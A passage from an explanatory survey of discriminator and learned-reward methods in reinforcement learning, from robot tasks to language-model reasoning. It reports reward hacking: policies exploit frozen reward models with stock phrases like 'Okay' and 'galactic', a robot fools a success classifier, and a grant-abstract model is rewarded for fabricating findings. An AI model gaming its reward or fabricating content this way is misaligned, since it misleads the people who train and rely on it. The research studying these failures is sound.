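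Suay, Brys and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from demonstration for shaping through inverse reinforcement learning*, replaced the similarity score with a linear function learned from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning. In a maze and in Mario, with 27 measurements per state, their agents learned faster and reached higher scores than agents using earlier methods.

### A correction for potentials that include actions

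If the potential depends on actions as well as states, the bonus becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), and its total over an attempt is −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. Brys and colleagues state that the ranking of policies still doesn't change. Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020), in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, explain that this is true only if the agent adds Φ back when it chooses an action.

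Without this correction, even a good demonstration can mislead the agent. In the detour example, suppose the demonstrator took the short route, so its first step has a potential of 0.5 and the detour's first step has a potential of 0. The shaped values are 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for the short route and 0.729 for the detour. An agent that picks the higher value takes the detour because nobody demonstrated it. Adding the potentials back restores the true values, 0.9 and 0.729.

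In Mario, Brys and colleagues used the potential only to set the agent's starting value estimates, which avoids the problem. In Cart Pole, they also added the bonus to the reward, so the guarantee would hold there only with the correction.

Wu and colleagues apply the correction throughout. Before reinforcement learning begins, they train a generator to produce state-action pairs like the demonstrated ones and a discriminator to tell the two apart. They then freeze the discriminator and use its score, multiplied by a constant, as the potential. They don't train the discriminator on the agent's behaviour, so the bonuses don't change as the agent improves. A second version uses a *normalizing flow*, a network that estimates how probable each state-action pair is in the demonstrations.

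The experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to put a peg in a hole or move an object to a target. The reward was 0 for success and −1 at all other steps. Reinforcement learning alone never found the goal. The flow version learned both tasks, and the discriminator version succeeded in four runs out of five.

A simpler peg task was used to test bad demonstrations directly. The demonstrator lifted the peg much too high, in an area that the best path had to cross. Both kinds of potential still led to the optimal policy. A method that combined reinforcement learning with behavioural cloning was sensitive to how the two objectives were weighted, and one weighting produced a worse policy. GAIL failed even with nearly optimal demonstrations, so we can't learn much from its failure with the bad ones.

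On a real arm, the discriminator potential produced a good policy in about 200 episodes, while reinforcement learning alone made no progress. Performance then dropped temporarily as the agent tried to straighten its path and kept hitting the holder. The researchers made this task easier by fixing the arm's starting position and giving a partial reward for holding the peg above the hole. They also warn that a potential with sharp peaks around the demonstrations can trap the agent in a poor policy.

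### A discriminator that measures distance

The discriminator in a method called AIM learns something very close to a hand-written potential (Durugkar, Niekum and colleagues, 2021, *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*). AIM uses the goal itself as the reference, so it needs no demonstrations. An ordinary discriminator would be of little use here, because an ideal one would give every state except the goal a score of 0.

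AIM instead uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far we would have to move one distribution to turn it into another. Its discriminator can output any number, f(s). Training raises f at the goal and lowers it in the states the agent visits, with a penalty whenever f changes by more than 1 in a single step. The best f falls by 1 for every step away from the goal. In the corridor, this is the hand-written potential Φ = −k.

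Durugkar and colleagues note that γf(s′) − f(s) would be a safe shaping bonus, but in their experiments they used the reward f(s′) − b, where b is the highest value of f. This reward is minus the distance to the goal, and it isn't potential-based. It is still safe in deterministic environments because the agent can get at most one step closer with each move, so the shortest route has the smallest distance at every point. In the detour example, the short route earns −1 and the detour about −5.6. If moves have random outcomes, the objective also favours routes whose length varies less, which may not be the best routes for the task.

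In a gridworld where the agent had to go round a room to find the door, AIM learned to reach the goal after 100 updates. None of the alternatives learned to reach it, even with up to five times as much experience. AIM was also tested on four robot-arm tasks, combined with a technique that treats each attempt as a success at whatever goal it happened to reach. It sped up learning in three of the four and did nearly as well as a reward based on the true distance. In the fourth, the arm had to hit an object so that it slid to a target. Even the true-distance reward didn't help there, probably because the outcome depends entirely on the moment of impact.

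GAIL's reward, with the relabelled attempts as the reference, matched AIM on the sliding task but did worse on the other three. Ghasemipour and colleagues' exponential reward failed on all four. Durugkar and colleagues suspect survival bias, because this reward was positive near the goal and reaching the goal ended the attempt. When they rescaled it to be always negative, it performed about as well as AIM.

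### The two methods compared

The table compares an ordinary discriminator reward, added to the task reward, with shaping based on a hand-written potential.

| | Discriminator reward | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | Examples of good behaviour, from an expert or from the agent's own best attempts | A way to score states, such as the distance to the goal |
| Guarantee | The best policy stays the same if the reference is optimal, but may change otherwise | The best policy stays the same for any potential that is zero where attempts end |
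| Stability over training | The reward for a given step changes as the discriminator retrains, and becomes uninformative once the agent matches the reference | The bonus for a given step stays the same unless the designer changes the potential |
| Cost | Collecting examples, then training and tuning a second network | Design time, and sometimes a map or route planner |
| Typical failure | The agent copies flaws in the reference, or the discriminator relies on irrelevant cues | A misleading or badly scaled potential makes learning slower |

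## Discriminators and learned reward models

A *reward model* is usually a neural network trained as a classifier, like a discriminator, but its labels record how good each sample is rather than where it came from.

### Learning from comparisons or successes

A *preference reward model* learns from pairs. A person is given two answers to the same question, or two attempts at the same task, and picks the better one. Engineers then fit a score R with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

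P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.82. The cross-entropy loss is 0.20 if the person picks A and 1.70 if they pick B, in which case training moves the scores closer together. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. For a task with many steps, R can be the sum of the rewards along the attempt, and the model has to learn which steps made one attempt better than the other.

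A *success classifier* is simpler. It learns from states labelled as successes or failures and outputs the probability that a state solves the task. The agent's reward can be this probability, its logarithm, or 1 whenever the probability is above 0.5.

| | Discriminator | Preference reward model | Success classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a label | The sample came from the reference or from the agent | One sample is better than the other | The task is solved or not |
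| Source of new labels | Automatic | People, or a stronger model | People, or the task reward |
| Training against the current agent | In every round | Often none, sometimes in occasional rounds | None, or in every round |
| Ranking of behaviour after training | Disappears once the agent matches the reference | Remains, but is reliable only near the training data | Remains, but is reliable only near the training data |

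Preference models can be updated while the policy trains. In a method that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, which *ARMS* (2026) summarises, the current policy generates the pairs that people compare, and their choices update the model. But this requires new human judgements throughout training, whereas a discriminator's labels are generated automatically.

### Why a finished discriminator can't be reused

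Once the agent matches the expert, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for every move either of them makes. If we save the corridor's discriminator at that point and use it to train a new agent, the log-odds reward for every correct move is 0. Neither the expert nor the trained agent ever walks into a wall, so for that move the formula gives 0/0, and a real network's output depends on what remains from earlier training. The new agent therefore gets no reliable information about which move is better.

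Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, tested this with a simulated robot arm. GAIL learned to pick up and place one set of objects. The researchers then used its finished reward to train new agents on other objects, adding a bonus for each completed stage of the task and trying several weightings. The new agents failed. (AIRL's reward can be reused, but only under the strict conditions described earlier.)

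A discriminator saved from early in training, when the agent was clumsy, would still rank expert behaviour above clumsy behaviour, but a new agent could find behaviour that is neither. Mu and colleagues also tested ORIL, which trains a classifier once to separate successful trajectories from random ones. Agents trained on its scores never succeeded.

### Frozen models and over-optimisation

A frozen reward model still ranks behaviour when training ends, but it is not updated as the agent changes and produces behaviour absent from the model's training data. If the model overrates some of this behaviour, training pushes the agent towards it, and the score keeps rising while the real quality stalls or falls. This is known as *over-optimisation*.

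Robohub's *End to end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* describes a failure of a success classifier. A robot had to push a green object onto a red marker. It learned to move its arm in a peculiar way that was absent from the classifier's training data, and the classifier output a success probability of 1.0 although the object was not on the marker.

A language model's reward from a learned preference model can keep rising while the quality of its output falls. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model on two tasks, replying to counselling patients and writing stories. For each task, a frozen preference model supplied the reward and a separate benchmark measured quality. The reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the counselling benchmark peaked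 at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

The same thing happens with images. *MEND* (2026) trained an image generator using a model that scores aesthetic appeal as the reward. The aesthetic score rose from 5.2 to 9.7, while all the other evaluators' scores collapsed. When a different frozen scorer supplied the reward for the same number of updates, the other evaluators' scores only levelled off, but the images became much less varied.

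An imperfect reward model doesn't always cause a decline in quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a model that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. Errors do harm when they favour particular behaviour that the agent can learn to produce. More optimisation gives the agent more chance to find such errors, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between score and quality grows predictably as optimisation continues.

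### Retraining a success classifier

One way to stop the robot from exploiting its classifier is to add the peculiar arm movements to the training data as failures. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method, usually called VICE, that does this automatically. The user supplies examples of successful states but no demonstrations of how to reach them. The classifier trains on these examples as positives and on all the states the agent visits as negatives. If the agent keeps returning to a posture that wrongly scores 1.0, that posture soon appears often among the negatives and never among the positives, so its score falls.

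VICE is close to an ordinary discriminator, with successful states as the reference. It labels the example successes positive and all of the agent's states negative, so when the agent starts to succeed, VICE labels those successes negative too. Suppose a batch contains 100 example successes, all alike, and 100 states from the agent. The ideal score for a success is 1 if none of the agent's states is a success, 0.67 (100/150) if half are, and 0.5 if all are.

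The score can fall further when a task has several solutions. Suppose the examples are spread evenly over four correct arrangements of blocks, and the agent spends 40% of its steps in one of them. That arrangement makes up 25% of the positives and 40% of the negatives, so an ideal classifier would give it a score of 0.38, rating a correct solution as a probable failure.

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem with a similar method in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*. Their agent moved blocks around a grid to follow instructions, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square, and received a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's output was above 0.5. Training went well at first, but the agent's performance began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps. To address this, the researchers dropped the agent's highest-scoring states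 from the classifier's negative examples, since these were the most likely to be real successes. Dropping the top 75% worked best. The agent then succeeded in 99.5% of attempts, compared with 99.9% for the best agent trained on the true reward.

This remedy is a compromise, because the highest-scoring states also include the near misses and exploits that the classifier most needs as negatives. The method also needs many examples. With 8,000 example goal states, the agent succeeded 60% of the time, and the best results required more than 100,000. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) reports that VICE can need several thousand examples, and reduces that number by asking the user to label a few dozen of the agent's states during training.

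Bahdanau and colleagues' classifier remained useful after training. When they made all the red squares immovable, the agent's success rate on instructions about red squares fell from 98% to 52%. Further training with the frozen classifier as the reward raised the rate to 69.3%. This recovered less than half of the drop, even though nearly all of these tasks could still be solved.

### Does retraining cure over-optimisation?

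*Cooper* (2025) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, using either a frozen reward model or one updated along with the policy. With the frozen reward model, the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, and test accuracy fell from 58% to below 52%. With the updated one, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. Updating the reward model therefore prevented the collapse, but the final accuracy was about the same as in the frozen run just before the collapse.

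Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of retraining. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges so they could measure the true quality of every answer. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the large model compared pairs of answers, and a much smaller reward model learned from those comparisons. The policy then trained on the small model's scores.

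Over-optimisation decreased with each round, but the gains got smaller after the third, and some remained after the fourth under every design tested. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far gave the best results, though it takes more computation each round. Training only on the newest comparisons was better than not retraining, but not as good as keeping the old ones.

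Retraining also made it harder to decide where each round should start. If the policy carried on from the previous round, it could fail to recover from earlier over-optimisation. In one such set-up, its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the original policy each time was the most reliable choice, but it lost the previous round's progress. The experiment also favoured retraining in one respect, because the simulated judge defined true quality and so was never wrong, whereas human judges make mistakes and cost more.

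Baldo and colleagues tried to repair their counselling reward model. They collected the faults that the policy had exploited and built about 15,000 new pairs in which a good reply without these faults was preferred to one that had them. They then trained a new reward model on these and the original 30,000 pairs. A new policy exploited this model too. The benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and most of the exploits were different from before. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on test comparisons (78.5% and 78.6%), so this accuracy doesn't show how well a model will hold up under optimisation.

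The new model was again frozen during training, so this experiment tests a single repair, not continuous retraining. Baldo and colleagues' main method is closer to continuous retraining. Every five steps, a second language model examines 32 recent answers for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can then write a new penalty, and each penalty that applies to an answer lowers that answer's reward by 0.5. With these penalties, the final benchmark scores were 3.80 for counselling and 60.5 for writing, well above the 3.37 and 54.8 without them. Both scores had peaked earlier, at 3.92 and 62.1, so quality still declined slightly towards the end.

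*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations and updates it as they change. The paper describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed.

These results suggest that retraining reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it. It works best when it is frequent and keeps the old data. An ordinary discriminator can be retrained frequently without extra labelling effort, but only because its labels don't involve judging quality. Where the task reward can supply labels of quality, we can frequently retrain on those instead.

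### DrS: separating successes from failures

DrS ("dense reward learning from stages"), by Mu and colleagues, keeps GAIL's basic structure but changes the labels. It trains the discriminator to separate successful trajectories from failed ones, as determined by the sparse task reward. The agent's successes therefore count as positives and its failures as negatives, however good the agent becomes. DrS also stores old trajectories, so the discriminator still has failures to learn from when the agent almost never fails.

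Suppose that 100 successful runs and 100 failed runs all start in the first cell of the corridor. Of the failed runs, 40 reach the fifth cell and 10 reach the ninth. If we count each run once per cell, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.50 for the first cell, 0.71 for the fifth and 0.91 for the ninth. Unlike an ordinary discriminator's scores, these rise towards the goal, and they don't all fall to 0.5 when the agent matches an expert.

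For longer tasks, DrS divides the task into stages and trains a discriminator for each one. A simple program detects which stage the robot has reached. For stage k, the positives are trajectories that got beyond stage k, and the negatives are those that didn't. If s′ is a state in stage k, its reward is

R(s′) = k + α × tanh(f_k(s′))

where f_k is the score from that stage's discriminator. The function tanh keeps the second term between −α and α. With α = 1/3, the value Mu and colleagues used, the reward in stage 1 lies between 0.67 and 1.33, and in stage 2 between 1.67 and 2.33. Even if a discriminator is badly wrong, a state in a later stage always has a higher reward than one in an earlier stage. This limits how much a new agent can gain by exploiting the discriminator's errors.

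The experiments used three families of simulated robot tasks. In each family, one agent practised on training objects while the discriminators learned. The researchers then froze the reward and used it to train new agents from scratch on different objects.

| Task family | Stages the program detects | Training objects | Test objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-Place | Object grasped; object within 2.5 cm of the goal; robot and object still | 74 | about 1,600 |
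| Turn Faucet | Handle moving; handle at the target angle | 10 | 50 |
| Open Cabinet Door | Handle grasped; door open far enough; door still | 4 | 6 |

Nearly all of the more than 1,000 variants belong to Pick-and-Place, so the evidence of transfer to new objects is much broader there than for cabinet doors.

Mu and colleagues compared the DrS reward with four others, using five random seeds and the same learning algorithm, SAC. The simplest was a *semi-sparse* reward, which gives k points in stage k and nothing more. Agents trained on it had limited success, and DrS did better in all three families. In Pick-and-Place and Turn Faucet, DrS performed about as well as the benchmark's human-written reward, but it did worse on cabinet doors.

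The other two were ORIL and the version of VICE with user queries, and neither had any success. The VICE version failed even on the training objects, although the researchers set no limit on how many states it could check for success. They suspect that a classifier of final success gives too little guidance early on, when every state is far from success and gets a low score. DrS avoids this by scoring all the states along a successful trajectory.

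With two stages instead of three, the Pick-and-Place reward still worked, but new agents learned more slowly. With only one stage, the first agent learned the training objects about as well as before, but its reward failed to train new agents. Labelling by success and failure is therefore not enough to make a reward reusable in practice, even though it keeps the discriminator's output from ending at 0.5. GAIL's reward failed even with the stage bonuses added, so this task family needed both the stages and the success-and-failure labels.

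The exact definition of a stage mattered less. Agents learned about as fast when an object counted as placed within 5 or 10 centimetres of the goal as when it had to be within 2.5.

Detecting stages takes some task knowledge, but much less than writing a full reward. The human-written reward for opening cabinet doors has more than 100 lines of code and over 20 adjustable numbers, and took its designers more than a month. The stage detectors take seven lines and one adjustable number, though they rely on an existing function that checks whether the robot has grasped something. On a real robot, detecting stages might require touch sensors or cameras, but the detectors are needed only during training, and most such robots train in simulation first.

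DrS can work without demonstrations, but these experiments used 100 or 200 demonstrations per task family, collected from an agent already trained with reinforcement learning. The experiments therefore don't show that DrS can reach a first success in a hard task without demonstrations.

### Ranking attempts by the task reward

A reward model can also learn from comparisons without human judges. *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021) presents SORS, a method that stores the agent's attempts, ranks pairs of them by their return on the sparse reward, and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward for every step to these rankings. The agent trains only on this learned reward, and the model continues to learn from new attempts.

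In tests on six simulated robot tasks, with five runs per task, the reward arrived as a lump sum every 20 steps. SORS learned faster than SAC with this delayed reward on all six. On every task except Half Cheetah, it also did about as well as SAC with the normal reward at each step, or better.

Memarian and colleagues also proved that two rewards have the same optimal policies if they rank all possible trajectories in the same order and the environment has no randomness. If outcomes are random, rewards with the same ranking can have different optimal policies. For example, one of the two levers from earlier always gives a reward of 1, and the other gives 10 with a probability of 5%. A learned reward that replaces the 10 with 30 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the second lever now averages 1.5 instead of 0.5 and looks better than the first.

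When the reward is strictly all-or-nothing, the theorem also covers very few learned rewards. In the corridor, all failures tie at 0, so a one-move failure and a two-move failure must also tie under the learned reward, which is possible only if each of those moves earns 0. Only multiples of the original sparse reward meet the condition exactly, so the theorem doesn't cover any denser reward. Memarian and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't strictly meet the theorem's assumptions.

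SORS also can't learn anything useful until some attempts earn more reward than others. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla make this objection in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards* and add a bonus for reaching rarely visited states. DrS without demonstrations has the same difficulty in its first stage, because its discriminator has no positive examples until an attempt gets beyond that stage.

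## Discriminator rewards in language-model training

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement-learning terms, the state is the question plus the text written so far, the action is the next token, and a complete response is a trajectory. On hard problems, models usually write a long chain of reasoning before the answer. A verifier then checks only the final answer and returns 1 or 0, so a response of several thousand tokens receives a single reward. Tasks such as writing poems or grant proposals have no verifier and therefore no task reward.

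The standard training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method. It samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those with above-average reward for the group. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight responses has a 92% chance of containing no correct one. The update is then zero, just as in the ten-move corridor.

The reference texts are answers by people or stronger models, or the model's own correct solutions. A discriminator that scores only the finished answer can provide a reward when there is no other judgment of the answer, but it gives no feedback on where the reasoning went wrong. It has to score individual tokens or steps to provide that feedback.

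### Scoring the finished answer

Expert answers often come without the reasoning behind them. A model could in principle learn its own reasoning by maximising the probability of the expert's answer, but calculating that probability means adding up every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, avoid this sum by learning a reward r(a, q) for answer a to question q. If a penalty with weight β keeps the model close to its starting version π₀, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(a|q) × exp(r(a, q)/β). To make the expert's answers as likely as possible under that policy, the reward's parameters should follow the gradient

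(1/β) × (E_expert[∇r(a, q)] − E_model[∇r(a, q)])

Each update raises the reward for expert answers and lowers it for the model's own, much as discriminator training does.

In RARO, one language model acts as both the policy, which writes answers, and the critic, which serves as the discriminator. The critic receives the expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and picks one or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, and the policy gets 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer. For a tie, each gets a fixed reward. The tie rewards that worked best on mathematics problems were 0.55 for the critic and 0.6 for the policy, so the critic gets more reward on average by declaring a tie whenever its chance of identifying the expert's answer is below 55%. Without ties, a policy that had matched the expert would get 0 or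 1 at random.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model must write an arithmetic expression that combines four numbers to make 24, and DeepMath contains general mathematics problems. For poetry, the score is the share of poems that GPT-5 preferred to the expert's. Supervised fine-tuning is the same method as behavioural cloning.

| Task and model size | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Training with a verifier |
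|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | not possible |

RARO came within 4 points of training with a verifier on Countdown, where checking an answer is easy. It fell 7 to 10 points short on DeepMath, where checking often means solving the problem. It also needed more training than the verifier-based method on Countdown, and the rewards of both critic and policy oscillated on poetry. When Cai and colleagues stopped training the critic on old answers, accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, because the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks that fooled the critic. Accuracy also fell, to 36.9%, when the critic classified one answer at a time instead of comparing two.

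*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAL, a method that classifies one answer at a time with a separate judge, which can be much larger than the policy. The judge receives the question and the finished answer, but not the reasoning. The reward is the judge's probability that the answer came from the reference samples, or 0 if the response is badly formatted. To keep the judge from distinguishing the policy's answers from reference answers too easily, training skips most of the judge's updates while its accuracy is above a threshold.

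The experiments tested RAL on three tasks with known correct answers: multiplying four-digit numbers, Countdown-Code (a programming version of Countdown), and working out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure. The known answers were used only for evaluation. The table shows the share of RAL's answers that were correct.

| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemical formulas |
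|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.5% | 44.9% | 94.5% |
| Verifier | 93.8% | 85.8% | 67.9% |
| Verifier's verdict × judge's score | 92.5% | 85.4% | 77.6% |
| RAL, smaller judge | 86.1% | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| RAL, larger judge | 94.9% | 87.8% | 81.6% |

With larger judges (4 billion parameters for multiplication and 32 billion for the other two tasks), RAL matched or beat the verifier, though it also trained for longer. Part of the improvement may come from arithmetic and chemistry already encoded in the large judges rather than from the reference answers. On chemical formulas, plain fine-tuning beat every form of reinforcement learning.

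RAL gives one score per response but still makes the reward less sparse. The judge tended to score nearly correct answers above badly wrong ones, so a group of eight wrong answers could still produce an update. Bou and colleagues suggest that this is why the model learned faster with RAL than with the verifier on chemical formulas, where it started with low accuracy.

RAL is mainly meant for tasks without a verifier. In one experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a 235-billion-parameter judge learned to write the abstracts of US National Institutes of Health grants from their titles alone. When five language models compared its abstracts with the real ones, they mistook the real abstract for the generated one in 35% of comparisons. The rate was at most 4% for abstracts by the untrained model and leading commercial models. Human scientists made the same mistake in 55% of comparisons,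 but their rate was already 44% with the untrained model's abstracts.

These figures measure resemblance, which is also what RAL rewards. The model increasingly based the hypotheses in its abstracts on preliminary findings, although it had only a title and no findings to report. RAL can therefore reward a convincing fabrication as much as a true statement.

### Scoring steps and tokens

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's reasoning into slices of at most about 320 tokens. A second language model, the discriminator, labels each slice sound or unsound. The reward is the verifier's score plus the fraction of slices labelled sound. A wrong answer with ten slices earns 0.8 if eight are labelled sound and 0.3 if three are, whereas the verifier alone would give both answers 0.

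The discriminator first learns from soundness labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. It then trains alongside the policy to distinguish the policy's slices from reference slices and to give labels that agree with whether the final answer was correct. It is therefore partly a discriminator and partly a reward model.

Liu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Training with the verifier alone raised accuracy from 54.0% to 56.3%. Adding a frozen discriminator trained only on the o4-mini labels gave 58.6%. Training the discriminator further to recognise the source of a slice gave 60.2%, and using both objectives together gave 61.3%. Nearly half of the improvement over verifier-only training therefore needed no adversarial training. The examination has only 30 questions, so the 1.6 points from source recognition amount to about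 half a question, averaged over repeated runs. A second model improved by 10 points, but over its accuracy before training, not over verifier-only training.

In another test, they stopped each response after three slices and trained on the discriminator's scores alone. Accuracy reached 57.7% after 6 hours, compared with 56.3% after 16 hours with the verifier. The model could therefore learn from feedback on its opening steps, even without reaching a final answer.

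Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AIRL-S*, use AIRL's discriminator with a reasoning step as the action and the question plus earlier steps as the state. The reference consists mainly of the model's own correct solutions, so this is a form of self-imitation. The policy maximises

λ × (objective for the discriminator's log-odds) + (1 − λ) × (objective for the verifier's verdict)

In the ideal case, we can work out what the step scores mean. If the reference is exactly the correct part of the model's current output, the density ratio for a partly written solution is

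P(correct, given the steps so far) / P(correct, given only the question)

Suppose the model solves a problem 20% of the time. A first step that raises this chance to 40% has a log-odds score of log 2, or 0.69, and one that lowers it to 5% has a score of −1.39. The score then measures progress towards a correct answer, unlike an ordinary discriminator's score. In practice, the reference also contains older solutions, so this holds only approximately.

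Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Jin and colleagues raised average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and programming from 48.9% to 57.5%. They also varied λ:

| Reward | MATH500 (mathematics) | AMC (mathematics) | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only (λ = 0) | 76.6% | 54.2% | 81.6% |
| Equal mix (λ = 0.5) | 80.2% | 59.0% | 83.3% |
| Discriminator only (λ = 1) | 79.4% | 57.8% | 80.7% |

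The mix did best on all three tests, but on the 83-question AMC test it beat the verdict by only four questions. The method needs a verifier to select the reference even when λ = 1.

Using the trained discriminator to choose among several solutions to a new problem also raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 55.3% to 61.3%. Because the reference solutions are all correct, the discriminator's ranking remains useful for as long as the model makes mistakes, unlike that of an ordinary discriminator.

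Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) reward individual tokens in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their critic learns from complete expert solutions, including the reasoning, and its log-odds are the only reward. They compared scoring every token, every fifteenth token and only the last token. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder test covering many subjects.

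| Training | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1% | 66.6% | 48.1% | 47.2% |
| Critic, last token | 85.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% | 43.3% |
| Critic, every 15th token | 78.8% | 67.6% | 50.6% | 36.6% |
| Critic, every token | 38.4% | 64.6% | 43.8% | 37.9% |
| Verifier | 89.0% | 83.3% | 53.5% | 48.4% |

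Scoring only the last token usually worked best and beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and test. Scoring every token could ruin training. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the critic's errors on individual tokens, which make the reward noisy. In some runs, the learned reward rose but accuracy didn't.

Token scores were more useful for finding mistakes. The researchers put a single error into a correct GSM8K solution and looked for the sharpest drop in the score. This drop was within one token of the error in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. However, the errors were altered numbers and swapped operators, much like those the critic had trained on.

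Scoring parts of a response separately doesn't automatically make credit assignment finer. Liu and colleagues average the slice scores into one number per response, and Fanconi and colleagues average the token scores and apply the result to every token. Both methods therefore discourage a good step in a bad response along with the rest. Jin and colleagues estimate a separate advantage for each step, so among these three methods only theirs directly reinforces individual good steps.

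### Style or sound reasoning?

Expert texts differ from a model's in length, vocabulary and layout as well as in quality, and any of these differences can be enough to tell them apart. A critic may therefore learn to recognise writing style instead of sound reasoning, just as the robot-arm discriminators used irrelevant cues in camera images.

Liu and colleagues used a discriminator to teach a model a reasoning style, and it worked well. They trained the discriminator to tell Gemini's reasoning from DeepSeek's, and rewarded the model for resembling Gemini. Human experts could distinguish the model's reasoning from Gemini's 82.3% of the time before the model was trained this way and 55.9% of the time afterwards, which is close to guessing.

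A model can also learn style without correctness. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix bugs in programs, with human fixes as the reference. When the discriminator provided the only reward, the model learned to make small edits like a person's, but its fixes were no more likely to work. When they applied the method to stories, a discriminator that received the full text relied heavily on length, and the model's stories grew alternately longer and shorter during training.

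Fanconi and colleagues tried two remedies. The first adds the model's own responses to the critic's training set, as positive examples if their final answer agrees with the expert's and as negatives otherwise. The second adds expert solutions with inserted errors to the negatives. If expert texts make up all of the positives and none of the negatives, a phrase that appears in every expert text and in none of the model's identifies the label perfectly. If they make up half of each, the phrase is useless, and the critic has to use other features to tell positives from negatives.

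They tested both remedies on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter model. The last column shows how often the critic scored a correct response above an incorrect one, where 50% is chance.

| Critic's training set | Model's accuracy | Correct response scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Expert text against model text | 31% | 62% |
| Model text on both sides | 56% | 77% |
| Also expert text with altered numbers | 58% | 78% |
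| Also expert text with swapped numbers | 56% | 84% |
| Also expert text with altered symbols | 56% | 85% |

The first remedy raised the correlation between the reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47, and adding the inserted errors raised it to 0.54. With both, the correlation between the reward and formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11. So the first remedy greatly improved the policy, while the inserted errors mainly improved the critic's ability to rank responses.

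The first remedy, however, both mixes the sources and gives the critic information about which responses reached the expert's answer. On a mathematics problem with one correct answer, that is nearly the same information a verifier provides. The ablation can't separate the effects of these two changes, and it covers only one small model and one test. An essay or a poem has no short final answer to compare with the expert's.

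AIRL-S avoids most of the problem by using the model's own solutions for both sets of examples that the discriminator compares. Damani and colleagues restricted what the discriminator receives. For bug fixes they removed the model's reasoning, and for stories they had another language model summarise plot, style and tone. The summaries made training more stable and led to better stories, but someone has to decide which features matter.

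Bou and colleagues argue that a capable judge can get past superficial cues without such help. They reason that once the policy matches the reference's length and formatting, the judge has to find deeper differences. Their results on multiplication and Countdown-Code support this, since larger judges' scores tracked the true error more closely. But the outputs in those tasks are numbers and short expressions, which leave little room for style. The evidence from grant abstracts is much weaker because there is no measure of correctness for them.

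The two groups' results also differ on Countdown-Code. Damani and colleagues' discriminator barely improved accuracy without a verifier, while RAL reached 87.8%. RAL's much larger judge and longer training probably explain the difference, because its smaller judges levelled off or got worse. But this is a guess, since the two set-ups differed in other ways.

### Multiplying by the verdict

When a verifier exists, Damani and colleagues multiply the discriminator's output by its verdict. Their method, VARL, uses the reward

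verdict × D

The table compares this with adding the two.

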